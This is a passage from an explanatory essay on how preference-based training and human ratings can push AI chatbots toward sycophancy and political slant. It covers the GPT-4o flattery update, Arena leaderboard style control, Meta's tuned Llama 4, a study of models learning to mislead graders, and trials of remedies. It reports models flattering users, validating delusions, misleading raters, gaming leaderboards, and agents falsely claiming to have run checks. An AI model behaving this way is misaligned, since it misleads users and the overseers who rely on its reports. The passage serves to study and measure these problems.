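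Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model, but supplied the full stories and used a newer language model that they had reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Even so, its accuracy didn't fall, whereas under the original set-up accuracy had fallen while reward rose. They did not rerun the other two settings or repeat the human grading. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of its problem descriptions cut short, and the researchers would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the result.

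Wen and colleagues defended their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that hiding the story from the reward model mimicked the situation of people who have no time to check a long article. The second argument has some merit, because nobody could read a story of several thousand words in three minutes. But the original paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention either limitation.

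The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such a model, but the graders' results still stand, because people approved more wrong answers from this model than from the version before it was trained. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead people, and say that training on users' feedback has already done so in real products (a ChatGPT update of April 2025 is the best-known case).

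### How a small preference becomes a habit

Companies usually convert raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is how much more appealing the first answer is than the second. If they are equally appealing, x is 0 and P is 50%.

Suppose raters compare two answers about the high street, one charming and slanted, the other plain and balanced. In this invented example, charm adds 0.5 to the slanted answer's appeal, and noticing the slant subtracts 1. The net effect on appeal is 0.5 for raters who miss the slant and −0.5 for those who notice it. Under a logistic model of choice, the first group picks the slanted answer 62% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time.

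If 20% of raters notice the slant, the slanted answer wins 0.2 × 38% + 0.8 × 62%, or about 57% of comparisons. The last column shows the result if a company takes the majority view of 101 independent raters.

| Raters who notice the slant | Comparisons the slanted answer wins | Chance that most of 101 raters pick it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 57% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% |

Adding more raters helps when their mistakes are random. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again, and averaging many ratings would cancel much of that noise. But when most raters make the same mistake, adding more of them only makes the wrong result more certain.

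The middle row applies to slants that favour one political side. If half the raters share the answer's view and miss the slant, while the other half notice it, the vote splits evenly. Recruiting raters from both sides would stop the reward model from favouring the slanted answer, but wouldn't teach it to prefer the balanced one.

Charm can win a slanted answer more votes without making raters less likely to notice the slant. If the slanted answer were as plain as its rival and 20% of raters still noticed the slant, it would win 45% of comparisons. Adding charm raises that to 57%, even though the same share of raters notice the slant. So a company that sees a charming, slanted answer win can't tell, without asking the raters, whether they missed the slant or noticed it and liked the answer anyway.

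A reward model gives each answer a score. Training fits these scores to how often raters prefer one answer to another, not just to which answer the majority prefers. An answer that wins 57% of comparisons with a rival gets a score about 0.3 higher. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that gap more precise but doesn't shrink the gap.

Training then enlarges the effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard form of training that rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If there are only two kinds of answer, their result simplifies to:

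new odds of a slanted answer = old odds × e^(β × score difference)

The number β measures how hard the training pushes for high scores. Suppose the model originally gave slanted answers half the time, so the old odds are 1 to 1. With a score difference of 0.3, the share of slanted answers rises to about 81% when β is 5 and about 95% when β is 10. A mild preference among raters can thus become the model's usual behaviour. The starting preference of 57% is plausible, since the largest effects that Sharma and colleagues found in real comparisons were about that size.

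The example leaves out every other difference in quality between answers, and in practice accuracy and usefulness will often outweigh a difference of 0.3. Training also has much less effect on answers the model rarely gives. If 1% of the model's answers were slanted before training, a β of 5 would raise that only to about 4%.

Shapira and colleagues also tested their theory of sycophancy in computer experiments. They found that reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above a correction, and that this changed behaviour in every set-up they tried. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends this reasoning to biases caused by changes in a rater's own state.

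### From errors to slant

Researchers who study errors can check raters' judgments against correct answers. Hosking and colleagues could check facts, and Wen and colleagues had questions with known answers. But nobody has an answer key for how many sentences a fair reply should give to shopkeepers or to people who can't walk far. An expert who wrote one would rely on their own view of what is fair, and research on hostile media suggests that people committed to one side are poor judges of fairness.

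Researchers can partly avoid this problem by planting a slant, so that they know which answers contain it. Chen and colleagues did this in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). They tested human judges on planted gender bias and errors, and on whether references and formatting swayed them. Researchers can also use the unaltered answers in such a study to measure how often judges report a slant that isn't there, provided those answers were balanced to begin with.

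The evidence on errors probably applies best to omissions that raters don't know enough to notice. The reward model in the reading experiment had no access to the story. That was a flaw in a test of reading, but raters judging slant are often in a similar position.

Raters can also miss problems when they have the facts in front of them. When raters judged whether an answer misrepresented the text it was responding to, they could see that text, but they reported the problem in only 2.6% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%. Misrepresenting a text is closer to slant than making a false statement is, because a summary can misrepresent an article by changing what it stresses.

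But some slants should be easier to catch than errors, because lopsided coverage is visible on the page, while a rater may have to search the web to find out whether a date is wrong. Confident wording might even make slant more noticeable. Although an assertive tone can make a false statement sound well informed, an assertive answer that gives only one side of a contested plan may sound like a sales pitch. None of these studies tested that. Many raters also compare answers in pairs, as Westwood's respondents did, which should make slant easier to notice.

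If raters miss errors that point in all directions, the reward model learns to give accuracy less weight, but it doesn't learn to favour any particular mistake. If the slants they miss all favour one side, each one can push the scores towards that side. A company might then see its raters' approval rise with each new version while the answers drift steadily in that direction. Using another AI model to grade the answers would help only if that model caught the slants the raters missed.

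## Records from deployed systems: a withdrawn ChatGPT update and public leaderboards

In April 2025 OpenAI saw test users' approval rise while its model's answers got worse. The company had updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people so much. The case involves a very large number of real users, but most of the evidence comes from OpenAI.

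### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, released on 29 April 2025, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed three days later and explains the training.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had helped limit sycophancy. The new model praised people, but it also validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's explanation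 fits the evidence that raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, but the company calls it an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

The model's hidden instructions may have contributed too. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the withdrawal. The earlier set included an instruction to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". If the text is genuine, this instruction about tone may also have affected what the model said, as training models to be warm did in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

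Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, which grade a model on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a release tracked sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some of them said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the staff's impressions, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

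OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the hidden instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and to be willing to block a release over behavioural faults even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to the judgement of staff who try the model by hand, and would sometimes let volunteers try an update early.

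### Who noticed the flattery

OpenAI's staff may have noticed more than its own account suggests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone reportedly found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style.

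If the employees are right, people who knew what to look for identified the fault before release, and OpenAI overruled them. Charm would then have hidden very little from the experts, and the failure would have been in how the company weighed their judgment against its metrics.

The A/B test doesn't establish that charm hid the model's faults. Users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily, but OpenAI doesn't report asking them whether the model was flattering anyone. Some may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it.

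An average can also hide a minority who noticed and objected. Suppose one user in ten dislikes the flattery so much that they always prefer the old version, while the other nine prefer the new one 58% of the time. The new version still wins 52% of the comparisons overall, so a company that looked only at that figure would release it.

Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". These complaints show that ordinary people could see the fault, but not that most did. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even 100,000 complaints would have come from only 0.02% of them. People also complain about updates that have nothing wrong with them, and we have no rate for those false alarms to compare with these complaints.

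The person who asked about soggy cereal already knew the right answer, which made the flattery easy to spot. People who brought the chatbot something they cared about were in a worse position to notice it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Because journalists looked for such cases, they don't show how common the problem was. They also don't isolate the effect of sycophancy. Still, the difference between the cereal question and these cases matches the one Vonk found between people who watch flattery and people who receive it.

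The version that OpenAI restored, an update from late March that staff called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. OpenAI withdrew the extreme version because of the outcry, but hundreds of millions of people still had a milder one.

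The milder version may have survived because flattery only becomes obvious when there is a lot of it. Another possibility is that people noticed the April update because it arrived suddenly, so they could compare the chatbot with how it had behaved a few days earlier. Westwood's respondents could also make comparisons, because they read answers in pairs.

People noticed that the ChatGPT update was too agreeable because its replies gushed. A model that agreed with people just as often in a dry tone might have stayed in use much longer, and so might one that favoured a political party.

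Some users wanted the warmth. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, people complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Votes between anonymous answers

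OpenAI's A/B results are private, but Arena, a public website, collects much the same kind of judgment. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types a question, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the visitor picks the better answer. The votes produce a ranking that influences billions of dollars of investment. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before taking its current name. By June 2026, it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes.

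Hiding the models' names is a strength because a model's reputation can't sway the vote. But the voters choose to take part, and Willison describes them as model enthusiasts, so they may not judge as other people do. A vote also doesn't show whether the person noticed a slant, just as a rater's choice doesn't.

### Style control

In August 2024 the researchers who ran the site tried to separate what the models said from how they presented it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method, called style control, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula. In the ordinary ranking, the difference in appeal between two answers is simply the gap between the two models' scores, a − b. Style control adds a term for each of four features: length, and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The chance that the left-hand answer wins is then:

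P(left wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each g is the weight that voters in general seem to give that feature. The researchers divide the difference by the total, (left − right) ÷ (left + right), and then rescale it. Twenty extra words therefore produce a small value when the answers are 500 and 520 words long (0.02) and a much larger one when they are 20 and 40 (0.33). The method actually counts tokens, the word fragments that models process.

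A computer finds the scores and weights that together best predict the votes. The researchers then rank the models by their scores alone, which estimates which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit after rescaling is a typical difference between two answers, the longer of two answers from equally good models would win about 56% of the time. That advantage is small in a single vote, but it moved some models near the top of the ranking a long way because they are close together.

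| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Three models that had shared sixth place ended up 14 places apart. The model in first place stayed there, so style alone doesn't explain its lead.

These adjustments can also remove credit that a model deserves. The site picks the models at random, but it doesn't randomize answer length, and some answers are longer because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning. An answer about the high street might be longer because it includes the shopkeepers and the people who can't walk far. If the models that cover both sides also tend to write more, style control will attribute some of their wins to length. Style control corrects for some of the things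 that make an answer attractive, but it doesn't measure slant, so a one-sided answer of ordinary length and plain formatting loses nothing.

### Llama 4 and the effect of tone

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, did very well on LMArena's leaderboard, but the version ranked there turned out not to be the one released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", that Meta should have made this clearer, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for people to inspect, added the public version to the site and tightened its policies.

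Surge AI, which has a commercial interest in criticising the leaderboard, says the customised version ranked second in the world. Surge also says that when the model was asked the time, it replied with bold text, emojis and paragraphs of flattery. The episode suggests that a developer can win votes by tuning a model to please voters, though the tuning may also have made the answers more useful. Since September 2025, the site has labelled the score of any model it first tested anonymously "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after its release.

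Later that April, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* examined the effect of tone. A Google model sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, judging only how the chatbot expressed itself. Very positive meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging. LMArena then added tone and the number of emojis to its style control formula. The customised Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

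In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. This may not be due to warmth alone, because the figure compares answers from different models, and the models that gave more positive answers may also have given better or longer ones. Once the formula accounted for model, length and formatting, tone had much smaller weights, from 0.029 for very positive to −0.043 for negative, compared with 0.238 for length. The weights aren't perfectly comparable, because tone is a set of categories and length is a quantity. Emojis made almost no difference.

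Warmth seems to win some votes, but far fewer than length does. This roughly agrees with the experiments in which a friendly tone changed people's judgments very little. The analysis can't rule out that warm answers differed in other ways. One odd result is that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some visitors ask the chatbot to insult them and vote for it when it does. The analysis also doesn't measure whether answers agreed with the user, which they can do in any tone.

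### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

The researchers said in 2025 that they would soon add the tone correction to every category. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers July 2025 to October 2026, records no such change. Correcting for length and formatting does seem to have become standard for ordinary chat, judging by the exception Arena announced for its search ranking in August 2025, after finding that style affected search votes differently. In May 2026 Arena also corrected two biases in votes from a new kind of contest, where voters had favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to.

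Two newer rankings measure more than preference. Arena launched the first in July 2026, and it combines votes with checks on whether a model's claims are true. Arena labelled more than two million claims for it and gives accuracy a default weight of 25%, but Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains that visitors have to switch this ranking on. It should penalise a charming answer full of errors, but a one-sided answer made of true statements would pass the accuracy checks. The second, the Alignment Index, was released in October 2026 and compares 27 models across 90,000 task sessions. It counts failures such as deleting files without permission or falsely claiming to have run checks. In late November 2026, Arena listed no ranking for sycophancy.

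Votes are a poor way to measure sycophancy because a sycophantic answer appeals to the person voting, so someone other than the flattered user has to judge it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy by 2022, three years before OpenAI made such tests part of its release process. Independent researchers now run broader tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios designed to elicit bad behaviour, including sycophancy, and found consistent weaknesses in most of the models. AI judges graded the responses, and the researchers checked their grades against human ones.

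Such checks are necessary because AI judges are biased too. In September 2026, Arena reported that language models acting as judges chose their own answers 70% more often than people chose those answers.

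## Trials of remedies: warnings, aids for readers and changes to how answers are graded

Style control corrects votes after people have cast them. Other remedies try to help readers and raters notice more, or have a model do the judging. The evidence for them is patchy, because trials of warnings have mostly measured whether people were persuaded rather than whether they noticed anything, and most tests of aids for raters have used factual errors rather than slant.

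### Warnings that say which way a model leans

Warning people about a slanted writing assistant didn't protect their opinions, and labels barely changed what shoppers chose. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested a more pointed warning on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the view most academic economists hold, as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

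A quarter of the participants started the conversation without a warning. Another quarter first read a general warning that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, so Republicans read about progressive websites and Democrats about conservative ones. Half of that group also read about Sam Altman's political donations and statements, and saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi or Donald Trump.

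Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 after the partisan warning and by 0.86 after the version with Altman. The two warnings therefore reduced the chatbot's effect by 23% and 28%, and both reduced it significantly more than the general warning did.

Just telling people that an AI wrote something seems to do little. Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling messages as AI-written did not reduce their effect. In Cheng's second experiment, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but the advice affected their judgment of the quarrel just as much.

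A pointed warning may work better because it tells people how to adjust. People can correct a bathroom scale's reading if they know it is two kilos too heavy, but not if they know only that the scale is unreliable. A pointed warning also supplies a motive and an opponent, which Friestad and Wright's theory and the research on hostile media both suggest should matter. The transcripts fit this explanation, since people wrote and argued more after the stronger warning and showed little sign of simply dismissing what the chatbot told them.

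But the warning made people resist answers that were probably sound. Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34.4% of those who got no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning. The warnings also slightly lowered people's trust in AI in general and made them less willing to let a chatbot challenge their opinions again.

Nor can the warnings have helped people find a real slant in the answers. Republicans and Democrats talked to the same model with the same instructions, and both groups discounted it after reading that it leaned the other way. This looks like a change in threshold rather than sensitivity, although nobody can calculate either without an even-handed chatbot for comparison. (The participants who argued back did have some grounds for it. The chatbot decided for itself what economists agree on, and it picked its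 arguments to persuade.)

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only warnings that the model leaned against the reader's party. A sycophantic chatbot leans towards the reader, so an accurate warning about it would give people no opponent to resist and might work much less well.

### Highlighting biased words

Showing people where the bias is should do less damage to their trust in sound answers. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* tested six aids of this kind on 214 people, using news written by humans. Participants read nine short statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, with one of the aids or with none. They then marked the biased words in six statements about abortion, all without an aid. The test therefore measured what people had learned, not how well they did while using an aid.

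People who had seen no aid marked 25% of the words that the researchers considered biased, and 77% of the words they marked were correct. Those who had seen biased words highlighted in grey marked 37%, and 82% of the words they marked were correct. Highlighting therefore improved sensitivity, which no warning in the other studies has been shown to do. Sensitivity, measured as d′, rose by about 0.25 from 0.96, but the margin of error runs from 0.05 to 0.46, so the gain could be very small.

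The gauge, which sorted statements into low, medium and high bias, raised the share of biased words that people found by about as much as highlighting did. Because its effect on d′ was not significant, the researchers suspect that it taught people how many words to mark rather than which ones. That may be too pessimistic, since the gauge group's average d′ was 1.20, not far below the highlighting group's 1.28, and the experiment, with about 30 people in each group, was too small to show whether the two differ.

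A plain bar that showed the same percentage as the gauge, but without labels for low or high, backfired. People who saw it perceived less bias than people who saw no aid. They may have thought a bar one-third full meant the statement was fairly unbiased, although the researchers counted anything above 30% as highly biased. A company that put an unlabeled bias score beside its chatbot's answers could mislead users in the same way.

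Both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own views. The drop in d′ was roughly as large as the gain from highlighting, the best aid, and the aids didn't remove it.

Highlighting also can't show what an answer leaves out. In the answer about the high street, it could mark "busier cafés" if the phrase were loaded, but it couldn't reveal that the answer never mentions people who can't walk far. The researchers suggest combining highlights with alternative viewpoints, though this experiment didn't test that. The combination would resemble the paired comparisons in which Westwood's respondents did perceive slant.

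### Help for raters

Other models could help raters. A second model can write a critique, listing an answer's faults before the rater grades it. In a method called debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts and the rater decides between them. Researchers have mostly tried these methods on questions with a known answer, such as whether a computer program contains a bug, so the results show how well raters catch errors rather than how well they notice bias.

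Both could also help with slant, because a critic can name what an answer left out. If it points out that an answer ignores residents who can't walk far, the rater doesn't need to have thought of them. But the critic may overlook the same people as the model it is criticising. The rater could then miss them too, just as Skitka's students missed events that their aid didn't announce. Debate should reduce this risk if training rewards each model for finding gaps in the other's case. The rater still has to judge the exchange, though, and people in the debating trial were poor at noticing when their partner made false claims.

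A simpler remedy is to ask raters for separate scores on accuracy, tone and balance, but one score may still influence another. Hosking's raters had separate boxes for separate errors, and a halo effect still spread from one to another. In the highlighting experiment, participants rated each statement for bias and for emotionality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.71. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because emotional language and bias often occur together. But a rater who uses emotional tone as a guide to bias will miss a slanted answer that is calm and polite.

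Experts would probably catch more omissions, since they know more of the points an answer should include, but they wouldn't necessarily agree with each other. To make their answer key, the researchers in the highlighting experiment had three people with experience of the task mark biased words independently. Agreement among the three was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the two most experienced reached 0.61. All three had marked 119 of the words in the final key. For the other 97, two had marked the word and the third agreed after discussion. Knowledge of the subject can also be a problem, because better-informed partisans saw more hostile bias in the Beirut news coverage than less-informed ones did.

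The remedy aimed most directly at charm is to rewrite both answers in the same style before anyone compares them. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewriting for a different purpose in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as flattery, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any quirks from rewriting would appear in both.

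A company could pass every pair of answers through a similar process, so that raters see both the charming high-street answer and a plain rival as dry lists of points. Raters couldn't then reward warmth, and the lopsided coverage would be easier to see. But rewriting can change the content. In Cheng's study, the friendly version of the disagreeing reply also softened the criticism, and a rewrite that added the missing objections would hide the fault that raters are supposed to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues used their pairs to study preferences and didn't test whether restyling helps raters notice slant.

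### Models as graders

The models tested in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were more susceptible to flattery than people were, which weakens the case for replacing human raters with models. The researchers wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and produced a flattering and a plain answer to each. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the flattering answer about half the time. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it roughly 75–85% of the time.

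With 100 pairs, the human figure could be off by about ten points, which is much less than the gap. But the flattery was crude. In an example about the benefits of exercise, the flattering answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praises the user's insight. Such gushing may have put people off, as a warm chatbot did when it agreed with them in Cheng's study, and subtler flattery might persuade more of them. The three graders date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better.

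Training on a preference this strong would make a model flatter much more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a grader that picks the flattering answer 80% of the time gives it a score about 1.4 higher. In Shapira's formula with a β of 5, that difference would raise the share of flattering answers from 1% to about 91%. The earlier example's difference of 0.3 would raise it to 4%, and indifferent graders would leave it at 1%. Real answers also differ in accuracy and usefulness, which would usually make the increase smaller.

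The study also tested four reward models. They chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. The researchers then retrained reward models with extra examples in which the answer that exaggerated a feature was marked as worse. Across all five features (flattery, length, lists, jargon and vagueness), the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and they did about as well as before on a standard test of reward models. The improvement is useful but modest, and the method requires someone to know in advance which feature to correct. The study measured only which answers graders preferred, not whether they noticed slant.

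### Models as editors

Models can also rewrite slanted text for readers. In a study described in *Can AI Debias the News?* (Feroz and Kunst, 2026), Kuo and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini's labels of which paragraphs were biased matched those of human annotators 92.5% of the time, and that people judged its edited versions less biased than the originals. Other researchers found that chatbots introduced factual errors and changed the meaning when they edited news.

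Feroz and Kunst ran two experiments with opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. For the first, they recruited 179 Republicans and had a model replace emotive words with milder ones. This had no effect on how trustworthy the headlines seemed, whether they seemed to tell the whole story, or how willing people were to consider the view they expressed. In the second, the model reframed the issue instead of just changing words, and conservatives' ratings improved on all three measures. Liberals didn't react against the new versions.

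The researchers also had six OpenAI models simulate the participants, matching their ages, politics and other traits. In the first experiment, the simulated readers responded strongly to word changes that had not affected real readers, so a newsroom that tested its edits only on simulated readers would have approved changes that didn't work. In the second, the simulated responses were mostly in the right direction but sometimes too large, and three of the models predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur.

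Tests on real readers are also imperfect, because Feroz and Kunst measured conservatives' impressions of the headlines, not how slanted the headlines were. If a reframed text seems complete but still leaves out the same facts, the edit has made its slant harder to notice.

### Questions from opposite sides

Researchers can compare a model's answers to matched questions instead of relying on one reader's impression. For example, they might ask a chatbot for the case for closing the high street and, separately, for the case against. If it writes three detailed paragraphs for one and a few bullet points for the other, even someone with no opinion about what a fair answer would contain can see the slant.

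Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Four models, including two versions of Claude, scored between 94% and 97%, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. When GPT-5 was the grader, its grades matched Claude's on 92% of the pairs. People grading similar pairs agreed with each other 85% of the time.

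Consistent graders can still miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, used as a grader, sometimes passed a pair of answers in which one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

A sycophantic model could also do well on such a test. If a chatbot tells both supporters and opponents of the car-free street that they are right and gives each side three good arguments, it has treated them identically. Anthropic's separate measure of whether answers acknowledge opposing views should detect some of this sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 46%, but many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay, where the user wanted the other side left out.

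OpenAI's test deals with agreement more directly. It has about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, and the wording of each five ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. The immigration questions include one about "racist border militarization" and one that describes the country as being invaded. GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults, including amplifying the user's political stance. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones, with the largest effect from charged liberal questions. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models.

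OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias. This sounds more impressive than it is, because most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, the rate among relevant responses could be up to about 0.2%, which is still very low. But Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every one of the Washington Post's questions with left-leaning arguments alone, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Post used different questions and tested the model in use at a later date, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show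 how much the measured bias depends on the test.

Later tests have refined the method. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan, asks the model to argue for and against each, and scores consistency in framing and in helpfulness separately. A model that helps both sides equally but writes more enthusiastically about one would lose marks only for framing. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gives models legally equivalent conflicts between different countries and adds control pairs to provide a baseline, similar to a false alarm rate. In 22.3% of pairs, one version of Qwen3.5 rejected the premise for only one of the two countries.

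Anthropic has kept using its own test, and its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% and 96% for that spring's models. By October its newest models had reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That editorial, on a machine-run website, found no published details of how many prompt pairs or which grader the company had used. A score of 99% leaves little room to show further improvement, and any remaining slant is probably of a kind the test doesn't measure.

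One such kind appears when a chatbot uses stored information about its user. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts in the days before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Comparing the two answers without memory showed how much answers vary by chance. Two AI judges, which weren't told which answers were personalised, rated how far each one leaned politically.

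With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The shift seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their tone and sources hardly changed. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers. These results are preliminary, and the effect is too small to expect a user to notice it in a single answer. A test that sends every question from a blank account would miss it too. A warning that the chatbot leans against the user's party would mislead users with memory on.

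### Who decides what counts as balanced

Each of these tests depends on somebody's idea of balance. OpenAI wrote the standard of objectivity for its test, the example answers that illustrate it and the instructions for the grader, which is also an OpenAI model. Anthropic also chose its own criteria. It concedes that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias" and has published its prompts and grading instructions so that others can change them. In 2026 it was working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political conversations and free expression.

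Fortune (2025) reports that Donald Trump signed an order in July 2025 barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that the order described diversity initiatives as a threat to reliable AI. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to adopt the current administration's view of neutrality, which the next administration may not share.

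Another option is to let the public judge how biased answers are, as the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that when the researchers told models to take a neutral stance, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality. But those answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, and a model could learn to use such words without covering both sides. Hall accepts that what people see as neutral may not be factually correct, and that a neutral stance can favour the status quo. For example, saying that "opinions differ" on whether to remove cars from the high street may help those who want to keep them there.

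Political bias in AI models can be measured against parties' votes and positions, which no AI company controls. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares the votes a model predicts with those the parties cast. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers compared about 148,000 texts by six models with the parties' positions on 107 issues. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that Grok was the only exception.

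This method gives a clearer answer than political questionnaires, whose results are fragile. Chatterjee (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varied the wording, language and answer format of one popular questionnaire and found that each significantly affected where models appeared to stand. But the political middle differs between Sweden and the United States, and it can move in either country at the next election. Parliamentary records also don't help with questions on which national parties have never voted, such as a town's plan for its high street. Somebody still has to decide whether an answer about the plan should mention residents who can't walk far before a test can check for it.
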